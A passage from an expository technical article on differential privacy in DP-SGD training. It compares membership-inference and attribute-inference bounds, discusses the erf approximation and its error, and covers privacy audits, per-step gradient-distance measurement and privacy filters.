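In the add-remove test, C replaces 2C, which halves the number inside erf and gives an advantage of 0.055. However, many implementations divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, Np, which increases slightly when a record joins the dataset. The noise in every coordinate then shrinks slightly, and an attacker who sees enough coordinates can detect the change. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) reported this problem in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. In their tests on small datasets, four implementations leaked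 more than the standard guarantee allows. The replace-one test is unaffected because both possible training sets have the same number of records.

### How accurate is the approximation?

Cherubin and colleagues describe the error from simplifying the mixtures as O(√(pT)/σ), meaning at most a constant times √(pT)/σ, and their proof gives a constant of about 1. For the Adult data, pT is 30, so the error term is about 1.55. The theorem then limits the advantage to 0.11 + 1.55 = 1.66, which is useless because no advantage can exceed 1.

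The error term is this large because the proof bounds the error as if the attacker could see which steps used the record. Bounding it with the chi-squared divergence instead keeps those steps hidden and gives a much smaller limit. For small p and σ well above 1, each step adds about p²/(2σ⁴) to the divergence, for a total of about 0.0008 over the whole Adult training run. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of the divergence, or 0.014. The proof replaces two mixtures, one for each candidate, so this error counts twice, and a strict limit on the advantage is about 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14.

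Cherubin and colleagues checked the formula against a privacy accountant, a program that calculates privacy guarantees numerically. With p = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two agreed to within 0.01 for up to 50 epochs, although the theorem's error term would be about 7 at 50 epochs and σ = 1. The difference grew to about 0.02 after 100 epochs. It was large when σ was below 1, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula there.

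When the formula is wrong, it probably understates the leakage. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) considered an equivalent simplification, which treats each step as training on the full dataset with a noise multiplier of σ/p. They found that it usually gives a lower ε than an analysis that accounts for the sampling. The formula is therefore better as a quick estimate than as a guarantee, especially when the noise is low.

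### What an attacker can do when the noise is low

Spreading a record's gradient evenly over all the steps hides which steps use the record. If the noise is low enough, an attacker can identify those steps. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) used this idea in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* to prove a limit on how private DP-SGD can be.

The analysis covers one epoch of M steps on shuffled data, so each record is used exactly once. In a form of the add-remove test, the attacker tries to tell whether the target record was present or replaced by an empty one. She knows what the other records contributed to each update, subtracts it, and measures what remains in the direction of the target's gradient. She then divides each of the M measurements by the standard deviation of the noise. If the target is absent, the results are all draws from a standard normal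 distribution. If it is present and its gradient has the full length C, one of them is shifted up by 1/σ.

Her strategy is to look at the largest number and say "present" if it exceeds 1/σ. When the target is present, its own number alone will pass this threshold half the time. When it is absent, the largest of M standard normal numbers rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). So if 1/σ is at least √(2 ln M), she has few false alarms, and her advantage is at least

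½ (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The leakage can therefore be small only if σ is more than 1/√(2 ln M). This threshold falls very slowly as the number of steps M grows, from 0.24 for 5,000 steps to 0.17 for 23 million.

The standard image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives 390 steps per epoch with batches of 128. The threshold is then σ = 0.29, and at that noise level the attacker's advantage is at least 0.44. If the algorithm samples records independently instead of shuffling them, a record has about a 37% chance of missing the whole epoch, and the lower bound on the advantage falls to 0.28. The erf formula, adapted to the add-remove test, would give only 0.07.

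For the Adult data, an epoch has 127 steps and the threshold is 0.32. The actual noise multiplier, 3.51, is about eleven times the threshold, so this result does not rule out the small advantage calculated above. Reaching the threshold also does not make training private. With σ = 0.29 on CIFAR-10, a numerical accountant gave an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25.

Ertan and van Dijk also measured how much the noise reduces accuracy. With batches of 128, noise at the threshold reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 43% after 25 epochs. With batches of 512, accuracy fell from 80% to 62%. These losses are probably larger than necessary, because apart from the clipping norm, Ertan and van Dijk had chosen the training settings for models without noise. Steinke and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 79% accuracy with ε = 8, a far stronger privacy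 guarantee.

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case assumptions about the attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. Their attacker needs to see every update because she looks for a spike in them.

### Why the final weights are harder to analyse

Cherubin and colleagues' proof also assumes an attacker who sees every update. She knows the parameters at each step, so she can calculate all the other records' gradients and learns nothing new about the target from them. An attacker who sees only the final weights cannot calculate these gradients. When the target takes part in a step, it changes the parameters, which changes the other records' gradients at the next step. Those gradients can therefore carry information about the target into the final weights, and a proof for this attacker must account for them.

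Cherubin and colleagues tried to get around this by calculating the probability that the target record had already affected the other gradients at each step, but this probability rises too quickly to help. After five epochs, the probability that the record has been in at least one batch exceeds 99%, so nearly all later gradients could carry some trace of it. A better bound would have to account for the size of these traces, which would require assumptions about the gradients that the original bound does not need.

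Steinke and colleagues solved the problem exactly for linear losses, where a record's gradient is the same whatever the parameters are. The target then has no effect on anyone else's gradient, and the final weights depend only on the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. For a record whose gradient has length C, the attacker in the add-remove test has to distinguish

Binomial(T, p) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

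measured in units of C. The binomial term is the number of times the record took part, and N(0, σ²T) is the accumulated noise.

In the Adult setting, the record adds about 30 to the sum, while the noise has a standard deviation of 217. The attacker's advantage is 0.055, the same as the erf formula gives for someone who sees every update. With this much noise, no single step reveals much, and even someone who sees every update does best by adding them up, so hiding the updates hardly reduces the advantage.

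In the CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.29, an attacker who sees only the final weights after one epoch has an advantage of about 0.07, compared with at least 0.28 for one who sees every update. Hiding the updates helps much more in this case because the attacker can't look for the spike.

### Guarantees for other losses

Hiding the updates can also help when the loss is not linear. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that for smooth, convex losses, such as the loss in logistic regression, the leakage from the final model stops growing after enough steps if the algorithm keeps the parameters within a bounded region. The erf formula, by contrast, keeps rising with T. Convexity helps because a gradient step does not push two slightly different sets of parameters further apart, so the noise from later steps can gradually cover up the difference that one record made.

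Neural network losses are not convex. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) proved in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* that leakage can level off without convexity or smoothness if the parameters stay within a bounded region. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for gradients that do not change too abruptly. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) gives a bound for smooth but non-convex losses that grows with the square of the region's diameter, while its bounds for convex losses grow only in proportion to the diameter.

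These results depend largely on the bounded region. If the region is small compared with the noise, the noise can hide whatever happened earlier in training. Large neural networks do not normally train under such tight restrictions. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) call Asoodeh and Diaz's assumptions unrealistic for such networks.

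No theorem can guarantee, for every loss function, that releasing only the final weights leaks less than releasing every update. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss for which the two leak equally. At each step, the gradient encodes how strong the evidence in the latest update is that the target was in the training data. The parameter accumulates this evidence in its higher digits, where the noise is too small to disturb it. A single clipped gradient is too small to encode such a large number, so Annamalai spreads it over the gradients of a very large dataset. In 10,000 simulated training runs, the leakage from the final parameter matched the theoretical limit for an attacker who sees every update.

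Nobody would choose this loss for a real model, but Annamalai leaves open whether the usual neural network losses have some property that rules out this behaviour.

### Measured leakage from final models

Cebere and colleagues tested neural networks with an attacker who supplies the target's gradients directly, but must choose them before training and sees only the final weights. When every step included her gradient, hiding the updates made no difference. This agrees with the linear calculation, in which the sum contains all the useful information if the record is in every batch.

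When an attacker inserted her gradient at only some steps, she reached the theoretical limit on leakage only if she could also design the loss and the batches were large compared with the noise. With small batches, Cebere and colleagues found strong evidence that hiding the updates protects the target, though less than it would with a convex loss.

Most real attackers can only add a record to the training data and cannot choose that record's gradients. When Steinke and colleagues gave attackers only this power, the measured leakage was below the value they calculated for linear losses. In one test, they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on conversations. The standard analysis gave ε = 8, the linear calculation gave 6.0, and the leakage measured by the attack was only 2.1. The linear calculation is a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee, because they also constructed artificial cases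 that leak more than it predicts.

A low measured ε may only mean that the attack was weak. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual-looking records during training. The model lost little accuracy, and the measured ε was close to zero under existing attacks that plant a record and examine the final model. They say that either filtered training is much more private than theory predicts, or researchers need better attacks. They proved that the filter does not weaken the standard guarantee, but they did not prove a stronger one. A hospital that needs a guaranteed limit would still have to use the bound for an attacker who sees every update.

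## Why can a general bound for attributes be no tighter than the one for membership?

The membership bound for DP-SGD relies on clipping, which keeps the gradients of any two records within 2C of each other at each step. In attribute inference, the two candidates are versions of one record that differ in a single value. Cherubin and colleagues showed that a bound that has to hold for any model and data cannot be tighter for attribute inference than for membership inference, even though one might expect the two versions to have closer gradients.

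### The counterexample

Suppose the attribute has two possible values, s₀ and s₁, and the attacker knows the rest of the record, φ. Cherubin and colleagues consider a gradient function that ignores both φ and the model's current parameters. At every step it returns

ḡ(φ, s₀) = (C, 0, …, 0) and ḡ(φ, s₁) = (−C, 0, …, 0).

Both gradients have length C, so clipping doesn't change them. They are 2C apart at every step, the distance used in the membership bound, so the limit on the advantage is the same in both cases, about erf(p√T / (√2 σ)). A formula that used only p, σ and T and gave a tighter bound for attributes would be wrong for this gradient function.

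A simple loss with these gradients is Cθ₁ for a record with the value s₀ and −Cθ₁ for a record with the value s₁, where θ₁ is the model's first parameter. At each step, every s₀ record used lowers θ₁ and every s₁ record used raises it by the same amount, and training adds noise to the total. The attacker in the attribute game knows the other records' values, so she can subtract their contributions and be left with the target record's contribution plus the noise. If every record is used in every step, she doesn't need to see the intermediate updates, because the final value of θ₁ includes every record's total contribution.

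The argument does not depend on the erf formula or its approximations. For any loss function and any two records from the replace-one membership test, we can define a new loss that gives (φ, s₀) the gradients of the first record and (φ, s₁) the gradients of the second, and leaves all other records alone. Guessing the attribute under the new loss is then the same task as guessing the record under the old one, so some attribute leaks as much under some loss as the worst pair of records does. An attribute with two equally likely values cannot leak more than that, because guessing it is itself a replace-one membership test, so the two worst cases are equal.

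The example also shows that a single attribute can account for everything a record leaks. The original Adult records have 14 attributes, but a loss can depend on only one of them, which then determines the whole gradient.

### Why clipping does not help

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to length at most C. It does not calculate what the gradient would have been if the person's age had been 52 instead of 39, so it cannot clip the difference between the two. Both clipped gradients lie in a ball of radius C, but they may be on opposite sides of it, as much as 2C apart.

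Clipping limits attribute leakage, since two clipped gradients are never more than 2C apart, but the same limit applies to two unrelated records. Cherubin and colleagues considered adapting differential privacy by calling two datasets neighbours when they differ in one attribute of one record. They point out that this does not give a smaller limit that holds for all data, because DP-SGD clips the whole record's gradient. Li and colleagues likewise say that clipping gives only a very loose bound on how far one attribute can move the gradient.

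### Labels in ordinary classifiers

Cherubin and colleagues call their gradient function contrived, and nobody would use it to train a useful model, but ordinary classifiers produce the same pair of gradients when the secret attribute is the label.

In logistic regression, the gradient (q − y)x is qx for the label y = 0 and −(1 − q)x for y = 1. Since the predicted probability q is between 0 and 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions. When both are at least C long, clipping gives each length C, so they are 2C apart, as in the counterexample.

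The same is true of any two-class neural network trained with this loss. The network computes a score from the features, and the label enters only through the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient is (q − y)v, where v is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters and does not depend on the label. The two labels therefore give gradients in opposite directions, however many layers the network has.

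Let G be the length of v, which for logistic regression is the length of the record x. The distance between the two clipped gradients is

min(C, qG) + min(C, (1 − q)G).

The table gives this distance as a percentage of the ceiling 2C for a record with G = 3.

| Clipping norm C | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 65% |
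| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the model becomes more certain about a record, one of the two gradients shrinks and the distance usually falls below the ceiling. A low clipping norm C prevents this by cutting both gradients to the same short length. The noise shrinks along with C, so the label is as exposed as any secret can be, even when the model is 99% sure of it. For the customer's birthplace in the earlier example, however, lowering C never raised the distance between the two gradients above 16% of the ceiling.

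With more than two classes, the gradients for two labels are not always opposite. Suppose a bank trains only the final layer of a network with ten classes, and the model assigns all ten equal probability. The gradients for any two labels are then nearly at right angles, and after clipping they are at most about 1.49C apart. They become exactly opposite if the model divides all its probability between those two labels.

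Existing attacks on training without noise exploit how a label changes the signs in a gradient. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) explains that, for a single record, the negative entry in the gradient of the final layer's bias reveals the true label. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) studies two organisations that hold different columns of data about the same people and train a model together. If one contributes only the labels, the other can work out every label in a batch.

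### Three secrets in one training step

A single training step is enough to compare attribute inference with both membership tests. The bank customer from the earlier worked example was not born abroad and earns more than $50,000, and the model gives that income a probability of 0.5. His gradient has length 1.5. The bank sets C = 1.5 and σ = 1 and takes one step on its full dataset, so p = 1. Because there is no random sampling, the earlier formula for two bell curves gives the best attacker's exact advantage, erf(d / (2√2 σC)), where d is the distance between the two possible sums of gradients.

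The last column assumes that both answers are equally likely to begin with. All the figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Distance d | Advantage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the customer born abroad? | 0.32C | 0.13 | 56% |
| Was his record used at all? (add-remove) | C | 0.38 | 69% |
| Does he earn more than $50,000? | 2C | 0.68 | 84% |
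| Which of two records with opposite gradients was used? (replace-one) | 2C | 0.68 | 84% |

The advantages of 0.38 and 0.68 are also the highest that any record could give in the two membership tests at this noise level. The contrived gradient function gives 0.68 too.

In this step, the customer's income leaks considerably more than his presence does. Compared with leaving him out, a high income moves the sum of gradients by C in one direction, and a low income moves it by C in the opposite direction. The sums for the two incomes are therefore 2C apart, while each is only C from the sum without him.

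The claim that a general attribute bound can be no tighter than the membership bound applies to the replace-one test. The attribute bound has to be looser than the membership bound for the add-remove test. In the counterexample, the bank would have to double the noise multiplier to 2 to reduce the attribute advantage to 0.38. Ertan and van Dijk describe the same factor of two in the noise for analyses that use the replace-one convention.

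### Does this contradict the reductions?

Yeom and colleagues convert attribute attacks into membership attacks with the same advantage, so on their scale no attribute attack can have a larger advantage than the best membership attack. The attacker who guesses the customer's income has an advantage of 0.34 on that scale, and the best membership attack has 0.38. The income attacker's other figure, 0.68, is higher because it is divided by the largest possible gain, and Yeom and colleagues do not divide by that gain.

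Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between training with one version of a record and training with the other is at most the sum of each version's distance from training without the record. For a yes/no attribute, the advantage is therefore at most the sum of the add-remove advantages for the two versions, which here would allow up to 0.77.

According to Jayaraman and Evans, earlier theoretical work generally held that attribute inference does not threaten a differentially private model that resists membership inference. The triangle inequality supports a weaker form of that view for what a model reveals about one person's record. If nobody can detect the presence of either of two versions of the record that differ only in the attribute, nobody can tell the two versions apart.

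A company that tests membership attacks only on its real records checks just one of the two versions of each record that an attribute attacker compares. Suppose C = 1, σ = 1 and G = 3, and the model gives a record's true label a probability of 99%. The real gradient has length 0.03, which gives a membership attacker an advantage of only 0.01 in one step. With the wrong label, the gradient would have been nearly 3 long before clipping and 1 afterwards. The gradients for the two labels are therefore 1.03 apart, and the advantage in guessing the label is 0.39. An attacker who knows that the company used the record, and sees no sign of a large gradient, can infer that the label is probably the one the model expected. She might have guessed this label anyway from the model's prediction. But if the prediction makes the sensitive attribute less obvious, a reassuring membership test could be misleading.

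### Audits with opposite gradients

Most software for DP-SGD reports ε for the add-remove test. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, argue that this overstates the protection of attributes and labels when the attacker already knows that a person is in the data. A standard theorem converts the guarantee. An algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy in the add-remove sense satisfies it in the replace-one sense with

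2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion gives an ε of 2 and a δ of about 0.00004. With ε = 8 and the same starting δ, it gives an ε of 16 and a δ of about 0.03, which is far too high for any large dataset. The theorem covers every algorithm, so it is loose for DP-SGD, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replace-one guarantee directly with a numerical accountant.

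Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether attackers could exceed the add-remove guarantee. Their first experiment closely resembles the counterexample. One record contributes a gradient of length C in one of two opposite directions, and the other records contribute nothing. After 500 steps, the attacker sees only the accumulated total and guesses the direction. From the attacker's error rates over 25,000 runs, they calculated the lowest ε consistent with those rates. It was above the add-remove guarantee and close to the replace-one guarantee.

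In a second experiment, on real photographs, Pradhan and colleagues trained the final layer of a large pretrained image model on 500 images from CIFAR-10. They picked an image that a reference model classified with low confidence, and found the wrong label whose gradient was most nearly opposite to the right label's gradient. Then they trained 2,500 models, half with the right label and half with the wrong one, and repeated the procedure three times. The attacker saw only the attacked model's outputs. When each training step used a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the add-remove guarantee. The attack was weaker at low sampling rates, particularly late in training.

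The results differed for a network trained from scratch on the Purchase100 shopping data. Attackers who could only replace one record with another never exceeded the add-remove guarantee, although those who could supply opposite gradients directly still did. Pradhan and colleagues caution that 2,500 models may be too few to reveal all the leakage at low sampling rates, so the weaker results do not show that the records were safe.

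These audits used records and labels chosen to leak as much as possible, so they do not show how much a typical label leaks. They do show that the add-remove ε is not a valid limit on label leakage in a fairly ordinary fine-tuning task. For this reason, some later work uses replace-one instead, including *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026), which concerns training on networks of linked records.

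### Hard to do and hard to bound

Attribute inference can be harder than membership inference without having a tighter general bound, because how well an attack works depends on the model, the attribute and the person. Zhao and colleagues' attacks, for instance, could barely tell a shopper's record from a copy with one purchase altered. Similarly, the best possible attacker has an advantage of 0.13 in guessing the customer's birthplace, compared with 0.38 in detecting his presence in the training data.

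A general bound uses none of this, only the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. These are the same whether the secret is the customer's birthplace or his income, so the bound must give the same limit for both. That limit cannot be lower than 0.68, because his income does leak that much. For his birthplace, the limit is valid but about five times too high.

Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this gap in an experiment on the Adult data. An attacker received the noisy gradient of one census record and had to say whether the challenger had changed one of its attributes. She measured the gradient's distance from the one she would expect without the change. Over 5,000 trials, these distances overlapped more between changed and unchanged records when the record was random than when Li and colleagues had designed it to make the two gradients as different as possible.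 A bank that tests only random records will therefore tend to underestimate the worst case.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

A tighter bound for attributes requires a limit on how much the gradient changes when the attribute does. Suppose one knew that changing the attribute could move the clipped gradient by at most κC, for some κ below 2. The limit on the advantage would then fall to about

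erf( κp√T / (2√2 σ) ).

For logistic regression, one can prove such a limit if the attribute is an input with the values 0 and 1. The two gradients are (q₀ − y)(u, 0) and (q₁ − y)(u, 1), where u contains the known features and the constant 1 for the intercept. The label y is the same in both, so the errors q₀ − y and q₁ − y have the same sign. Because u has length at least 1, the angle between the gradients is at most 45°. Two vectors of length at most C are at most C apart if the angle between them is 60° or less. So κ = 1, half the general ceiling, for any dataset and at every step. In the one-step example, this lowers the limit for the customer's birthplace from 0.68 to 0.38.

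The proof depends on how the bank encodes the attribute. Suppose the secret is an account balance in dollars, which is either −1,000 or 1,000. This entry is so much larger than the others that it determines the direction of the gradient. At the start of training, when the weights are zero and q = 0.5, the clipped gradients for the two balances are almost opposite and nearly 2C apart. Rescaling the balance column to run from 0 to 1 would make the proof valid again.

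Rescaling the inputs is not enough for a neural network, because its hidden layers can amplify a small change. Take a network with 100 hidden neurons whose outputs range from −1 to 1. With some weights, changing the attribute from 0 to 1 might flip every neuron from almost −1 to almost 1. The gradient of the output weights then reverses, and the two clipped gradients can be 1.99C apart. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network this extreme, but a general bound has to cover any parameters that training might reach, including after an attacker has planted records in the data.

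One could instead assume that the gradient changes by at most K for each unit of change in the attribute. But K would depend on the weights in every layer, which change during training and which nobody knows in advance. For networks with ReLU neurons, no finite K works in general, because the gradient can jump when a neuron switches on or off.

Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, make a related assumption. They split the loss into a part that depends only on public features and a remainder that also depends on the secret. Their privacy analysis improves if the remainder has a smaller Lipschitz constant, meaning a lower maximum gradient length. For logistic regression with a secret label, they can do the split by hand. If inputs have length at most 1, the full gradient can have length up to √2, while the part that involves the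 label has length at most 1. They say that for most applications the loss is too complex to separate the public and private contributions to the gradient.

Cherubin and colleagues were unsure what they could reasonably assume about the gradients without undermining the security analysis, so they measured the distance between the gradients during training instead.

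## Can an attribute's effect on the gradients be measured during training?

It is hard to say in advance how far a change of age will move a record's gradient, but whoever trains the model can check at every step. They have the current parameters and the whole record, so they can fill in a different age and calculate the gradient again. Cherubin and colleagues built this check into DP-SGD. Each step t of their version goes as follows:

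1. Draw a random batch, as usual.
2. For each record in the batch, fill in every possible value of the sensitive attribute in turn, and calculate and clip the gradient each time.
3. Find the largest distance between any two of the record's clipped gradients.
4. Write down the largest such distance in the whole batch, Rₜ.
5. Clip the real gradients, add noise and update the parameters, as usual.

The check does not alter the model. At the end of training, the trainer combines the distances into ‖R‖ = √(R₁² + … + R_T²) and puts this into the formula for two bell curves:

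advantage ≤ erf( p‖R‖ / (2√2 σC) ) + the error from simplifying the mixtures.

If every Rₜ were 2C, this would equal the membership bound. In the earlier logistic regression example, changing the customer's birthplace moved his clipped gradient by about 16% of 2C. If the largest distance in every batch stayed at that level throughout a training run with the Adult settings (30 epochs, batches of 256 and σ = 3.51), the limit on the advantage would fall from about 0.11 to 0.017. An attacker choosing between two equally likely birthplaces would then be right at most 50.9% of the time, instead of the 55.5% that the membership bound allows.

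### Results for an age and a purchase

Cherubin and colleagues tried the method on two neural networks. The first predicted income from the Adult data, and the secret was age, which could be anything from 17 to 90. The second used 197,324 records from the Purchase data, and the secret was whether the shopper had bought the first of the 600 products. For both, they chose the noise so that the membership advantage would be 0.10 after 20 epochs, then trained for 30.

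| | Adult, age | Purchase, one product |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 83% | 73% |
| Bayes security, membership | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Bayes security, attribute | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Attacker's success, membership | 56% | 57% |
| Attacker's success, attribute | 53% | 51% |

Bayes security is one minus the attacker's largest advantage, so the limit on that advantage falls from 0.12 to 0.07 for age and from 0.13 to 0.01 for the purchase. The success rates are for an attacker who has already narrowed the secret to two equally likely values.

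Solving the formula for Rₜ gives a typical size of about 58% of 2C for age and about 8% for the purchase, though rounding in the published figures means the purchase value could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. The figure for age is high partly because Rₜ is a maximum over 256 people and over every pair of ages, including 17 and 90. Closer ages, such as 39 and 52, would usually be harder for the attacker to tell apart. The purchase is one of 600 inputs, and changing it evidently had little effect on any shopper's gradient in a typical batch.

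These results cover two input attributes. Cherubin and colleagues did not measure a label, for which the distance can reach 2C. Another product might also affect the model more than the first one did.

The lower figure doesn't by itself justify adding less noise, even for a company that worries only about attributes. Going by the Purchase result, a noise multiplier of about 0.14 instead of 1.8, about a thirteenth of the noise, would give the same limit as before, but the formula is unreliable when σ is below 1. Changing the noise would also change the gradients, so the company would have to train and measure again.

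### The cost of checking every value

There are 74 ages from 17 to 90, so a batch of 256 people requires almost 19,000 gradients instead of 256. The analysis also compares 2,701 pairs of ages for each person, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. Ordinary DP-SGD took about twice as long as training without privacy, and the full age analysis took far longer than ordinary DP-SGD.

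Cherubin and colleagues cut the extra computation by about a factor of ten by estimating the largest distance between gradients instead of comparing every pair. They averaged a record's gradients over all the ages, found the gradient furthest from the average, and doubled its distance. By the triangle inequality, no two gradients can be further apart than this. The estimate can be too high by at most a factor of two. It comes close to that limit if 73 of the ages give the same gradient and one gives a different one, because the average is then close to the shared gradient. For a yes/no attribute, the estimate is exact because the average is halfway between the two gradients.

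Overestimating the distance makes a model look less secure, so Cherubin and colleagues state that the approximate analysis can never indicate more security than the full one. Yet for the Adult model after 20 epochs, they report a Bayes security of about 0.945 from the full analysis and 0.950 from the approximate one. The preprint and the published USENIX paper both contain this claim and these figures. They may have swapped the two numbers, or compared two training runs with different random batches and noise. Either mistake would be minor, since the difference is only 0.005, but a fault in the code could also explain the discrepancy.

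Their other suggestion is to use knowledge of the subject to pick the two values likely to be furthest apart, such as black and white for a pixel. This takes less computation, but it can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a logistic regression might have a constant, one feature s that runs from 0 to 10, and a score of s − 2. For a record with the label 1, the gradients at s = 0 and s = 10 are 0.88 apart. The gradients at s = 0 and s = 2 are further apart, at 1.07, because at s = 10 the model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, which makes the gradient nearly zero.

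### People who are missing from the batch

The maximum Rₜ covers only the records in the current batch. Cherubin and colleagues justify this by noting that a record outside the batch cannot influence that step. But the formula already multiplies by the sampling rate p to account for the steps where a record isn't sampled, so leaving the record out of Rₜ at those steps counts the same protection twice.

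This does no harm for most people, because the batch will usually contain someone whose gradient is more sensitive than theirs. But the measurement can understate the exposure of someone whose gradient is unusually sensitive. Suppose that changing one man's age moves his gradient by 2C at every step, while nobody else's moves by more than 0.1C. With the Adult settings, he is in the batch for about 30 of the 3,816 steps. Rₜ is 2C at those steps and 0.1C at the rest, and the formula gives an advantage of 0.011. An attacker who subtracts everyone else's contributions from the updates and adds up what remains can achieve 0.11, ten times as much.

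The remedy is to measure every record at every step, whether or not it is in the batch, but for the Adult data this would require computing about 127 times as many gradients. Research on individual privacy accounting, which tracks how much each person's record could have affected the model, suggests a way to compute fewer. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) recalculated the gradient lengths of all the training records only occasionally and assumed they stayed the same in between. Even when they recalculated the lengths only once every two epochs, the individual values of ε had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the exact ones.

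Yu and colleagues measured the length of each person's gradient, which matters for membership, but not how much the gradient would change with an attribute. Their results still show how much individual protection can differ from a single worst-case figure. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the individual ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the images were at the maximum. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, about 3% were. Images the model predicted badly had less protection. In a model that inferred gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35% higher for Asian people, the group with the lowest accuracy, than for Indian people, the group with the highest.

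An attribute version of this method would give each person in the Adult data a separate total. The unusual man would then have a high total regardless of which batches he joined.

### An error as large as the result

Cherubin and colleagues checked their formula against a privacy accountant only for membership inference. An error of up to 0.01 is small compared with a membership advantage of 0.12, but it could be as large as the attribute advantage in the Purchase experiment, which is 0.01.

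The proof does not help at this scale because its error term depends on the gradient's length, not on how close the two gradients are. Even with the tighter chi-squared calculation used earlier for membership, the error term is about 0.06 for the Purchase settings, so a strict limit on the attribute advantage would be about 0.07.

The true error is probably much smaller, because simplifying the mixtures distorts both distributions in nearly the same way when the gradients are close together. For a single step, the distortions cancel completely. The attacker's exact advantage is then p · erf(d / (2√2 σC)), where d is the distance between the gradients, and this never exceeds the value the formula gives. Showing that the distortions also cancel over thousands of steps would require a separate proof.

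### One training run and all the others

The attacker's advantage depends on the whole training procedure, including runs that could have happened with different random noise or a different value of the secret. The membership bound covers all of these runs because the ceiling of 2C holds for any parameters. But the distances Rₜ depend on the parameters at each step, which depend on the noise, the batches and the secret itself, so a different run would have given different distances.

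The trainer can't treat the result as a limit for the particular model that a run produced, as an artificial example shows. Suppose a bank uses all its records at every step, and the first update, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is centred on 0.5 if the secret is yes and on −0.5 if it is no. If the first update is above 3 or below −3, the loss function stops depending on the secret. Otherwise it depends on the secret until training ends. The runs with the smallest ‖R‖ are therefore the rare ones with an extreme first update. For these runs the formula gives an advantage of 0.38, or a success rate of 69%. But an update of 3 is 20 times as likely if the secret is yes as if it is no, so an attacker who sees such a run can be at least 95% sure of the answer.

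*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two ways of handling privacy losses that depend on earlier outputs. A privacy filter stops a computation before it exceeds a budget fixed in advance. A privacy odometer lets the computation run and tracks the privacy lost so far. The paper proves that filters can roughly match the ordinary guarantees, while any valid odometer must sometimes be slightly worse. Training to the end and then calculating a limit from the measured distances uses those distances as an odometer without the correction an odometer needs.

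*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) gives a simple filter, a rule for keeping total privacy loss within a fixed limit B. It measures loss with Rényi differential privacy, which compares two output distributions by averaging a power of the ratio between their probabilities. The paper proves that if the steps' losses sum to at most B in every possible run, the whole computation's loss is at most B, even when each step's loss depends on earlier steps. The proof discounts the ratio at each step by that step's loss, so the discounted average never rises, however the later steps are chosen.

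Their theorem applies to any pair of datasets, including two that differ only in one person's birthplace. For noisy gradient descent on the full dataset, Feldman and Zrnic keep a running total of each person's squared gradient lengths and shrink that person's later gradients to keep the total within the budget. A version for attributes would instead add up the squared distances between the gradients that different values of the attribute would produce for that person.

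Such a version would let the bank train for much longer. Suppose it uses all its records at every step with σ = 50 and wants to limit the advantage to 0.10. If a change of birthplace can move the gradient by the full distance of 2C at each step, the bank can train for 39 steps. If the change moves the gradient by only 16% of 2C, the bank can train for about 1,580 steps.

Feldman and Zrnic caution that a limit on one person's privacy loss is not by itself a formal guarantee, because in their setting the limit depends on that person's sensitive data. A limit for a single attribute has less of this problem because, given the current parameters, the largest distance between a person's possible gradients is the same whichever value of the attribute is the real one.

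When every step uses all the records, *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a better result. It proves that one can add up the squared privacy parameters of steps with Gaussian noise and compare the sum with a threshold, with no penalty if the parameters depend on earlier outputs. If the budget is fixed in advance, the erf formula is then a guarantee with no error term.

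Sampling batches at random makes this harder. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports that a filter based on a Gaussian approximation underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates. The Rényi filter remains valid with sampling, and the paper calls accounting based on it the state of the art.

Yu and colleagues instead define output-specific differential privacy, a guarantee that applies only to the observed sequence of models. Read literally, the definition holds for any ε, because it allows the probabilities of an event to differ by δ, and the probability of getting one exact sequence of noisy models is far smaller than δ. The individual values are still useful for describing a run, and Yu and colleagues found that they reflected how well membership attacks worked on different groups. But these values do not solve the problem of the extreme first update.

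### Averaging over several runs

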